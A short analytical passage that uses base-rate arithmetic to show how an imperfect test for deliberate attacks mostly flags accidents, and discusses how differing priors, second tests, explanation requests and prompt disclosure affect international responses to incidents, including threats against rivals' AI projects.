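Suppose investigators have a test for deliberate attacks that flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of accidents. If 1 in 100 serious incidents is deliberate, 10,000 incidents would include 100 attacks and 9,900 accidents. The test would flag 90 of the attacks and 495 of the accidents, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged incidents would be deliberate.

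If an agreement imposed a penalty whenever the test flagged an incident, about 85 per cent of the penalties would therefore fall on accidents. To make 90 per cent of them fall on real attacks, investigators would have to cut the share of accidents wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They could also require a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 77 per cent of the incidents flagged by both would be deliberate, but 19 of the 100 attacks would go unpunished. In practice, the same falsified log might cause both tests to fail.

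The result also depends on how common attacks are, which governments may judge very differently.

| Share of incidents that are deliberate | Share of flagged incidents that are deliberate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A government that already distrusts its rival might start near the bottom of the table, while the rival, knowing its own intentions, starts near the top. They could agree on the evidence and the test's accuracy and still disagree about whether an attack had occurred. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects have the same weakness if they depend on proof of intent. States could avoid the problem by punishing every serious incident, whatever its cause, but that would discourage warnings.

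False alarms do much less harm if the victim responds only by asking for an explanation. In the example, it would ask after 495 accidents, which would do little harm, and would still follow up 90 of the 100 attacks. It could also be fairly confident that an incident the test did not flag was an accident, since only 10 of those 9,415 would be deliberate. A state with a duty to warn would not need the test.

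A state that had ordered an attack could describe it as an accident. An attacker loses almost nothing by sending a vague message after the victim has found the intrusion, so such a message should reassure nobody. A prompt message that identifies the affected systems and helps the victim shut the intruder out is more believable, because it would ruin a real attack. It has to arrive before the victim works out the same facts, and a company that used all of the 15 days California allows would probably be too late.
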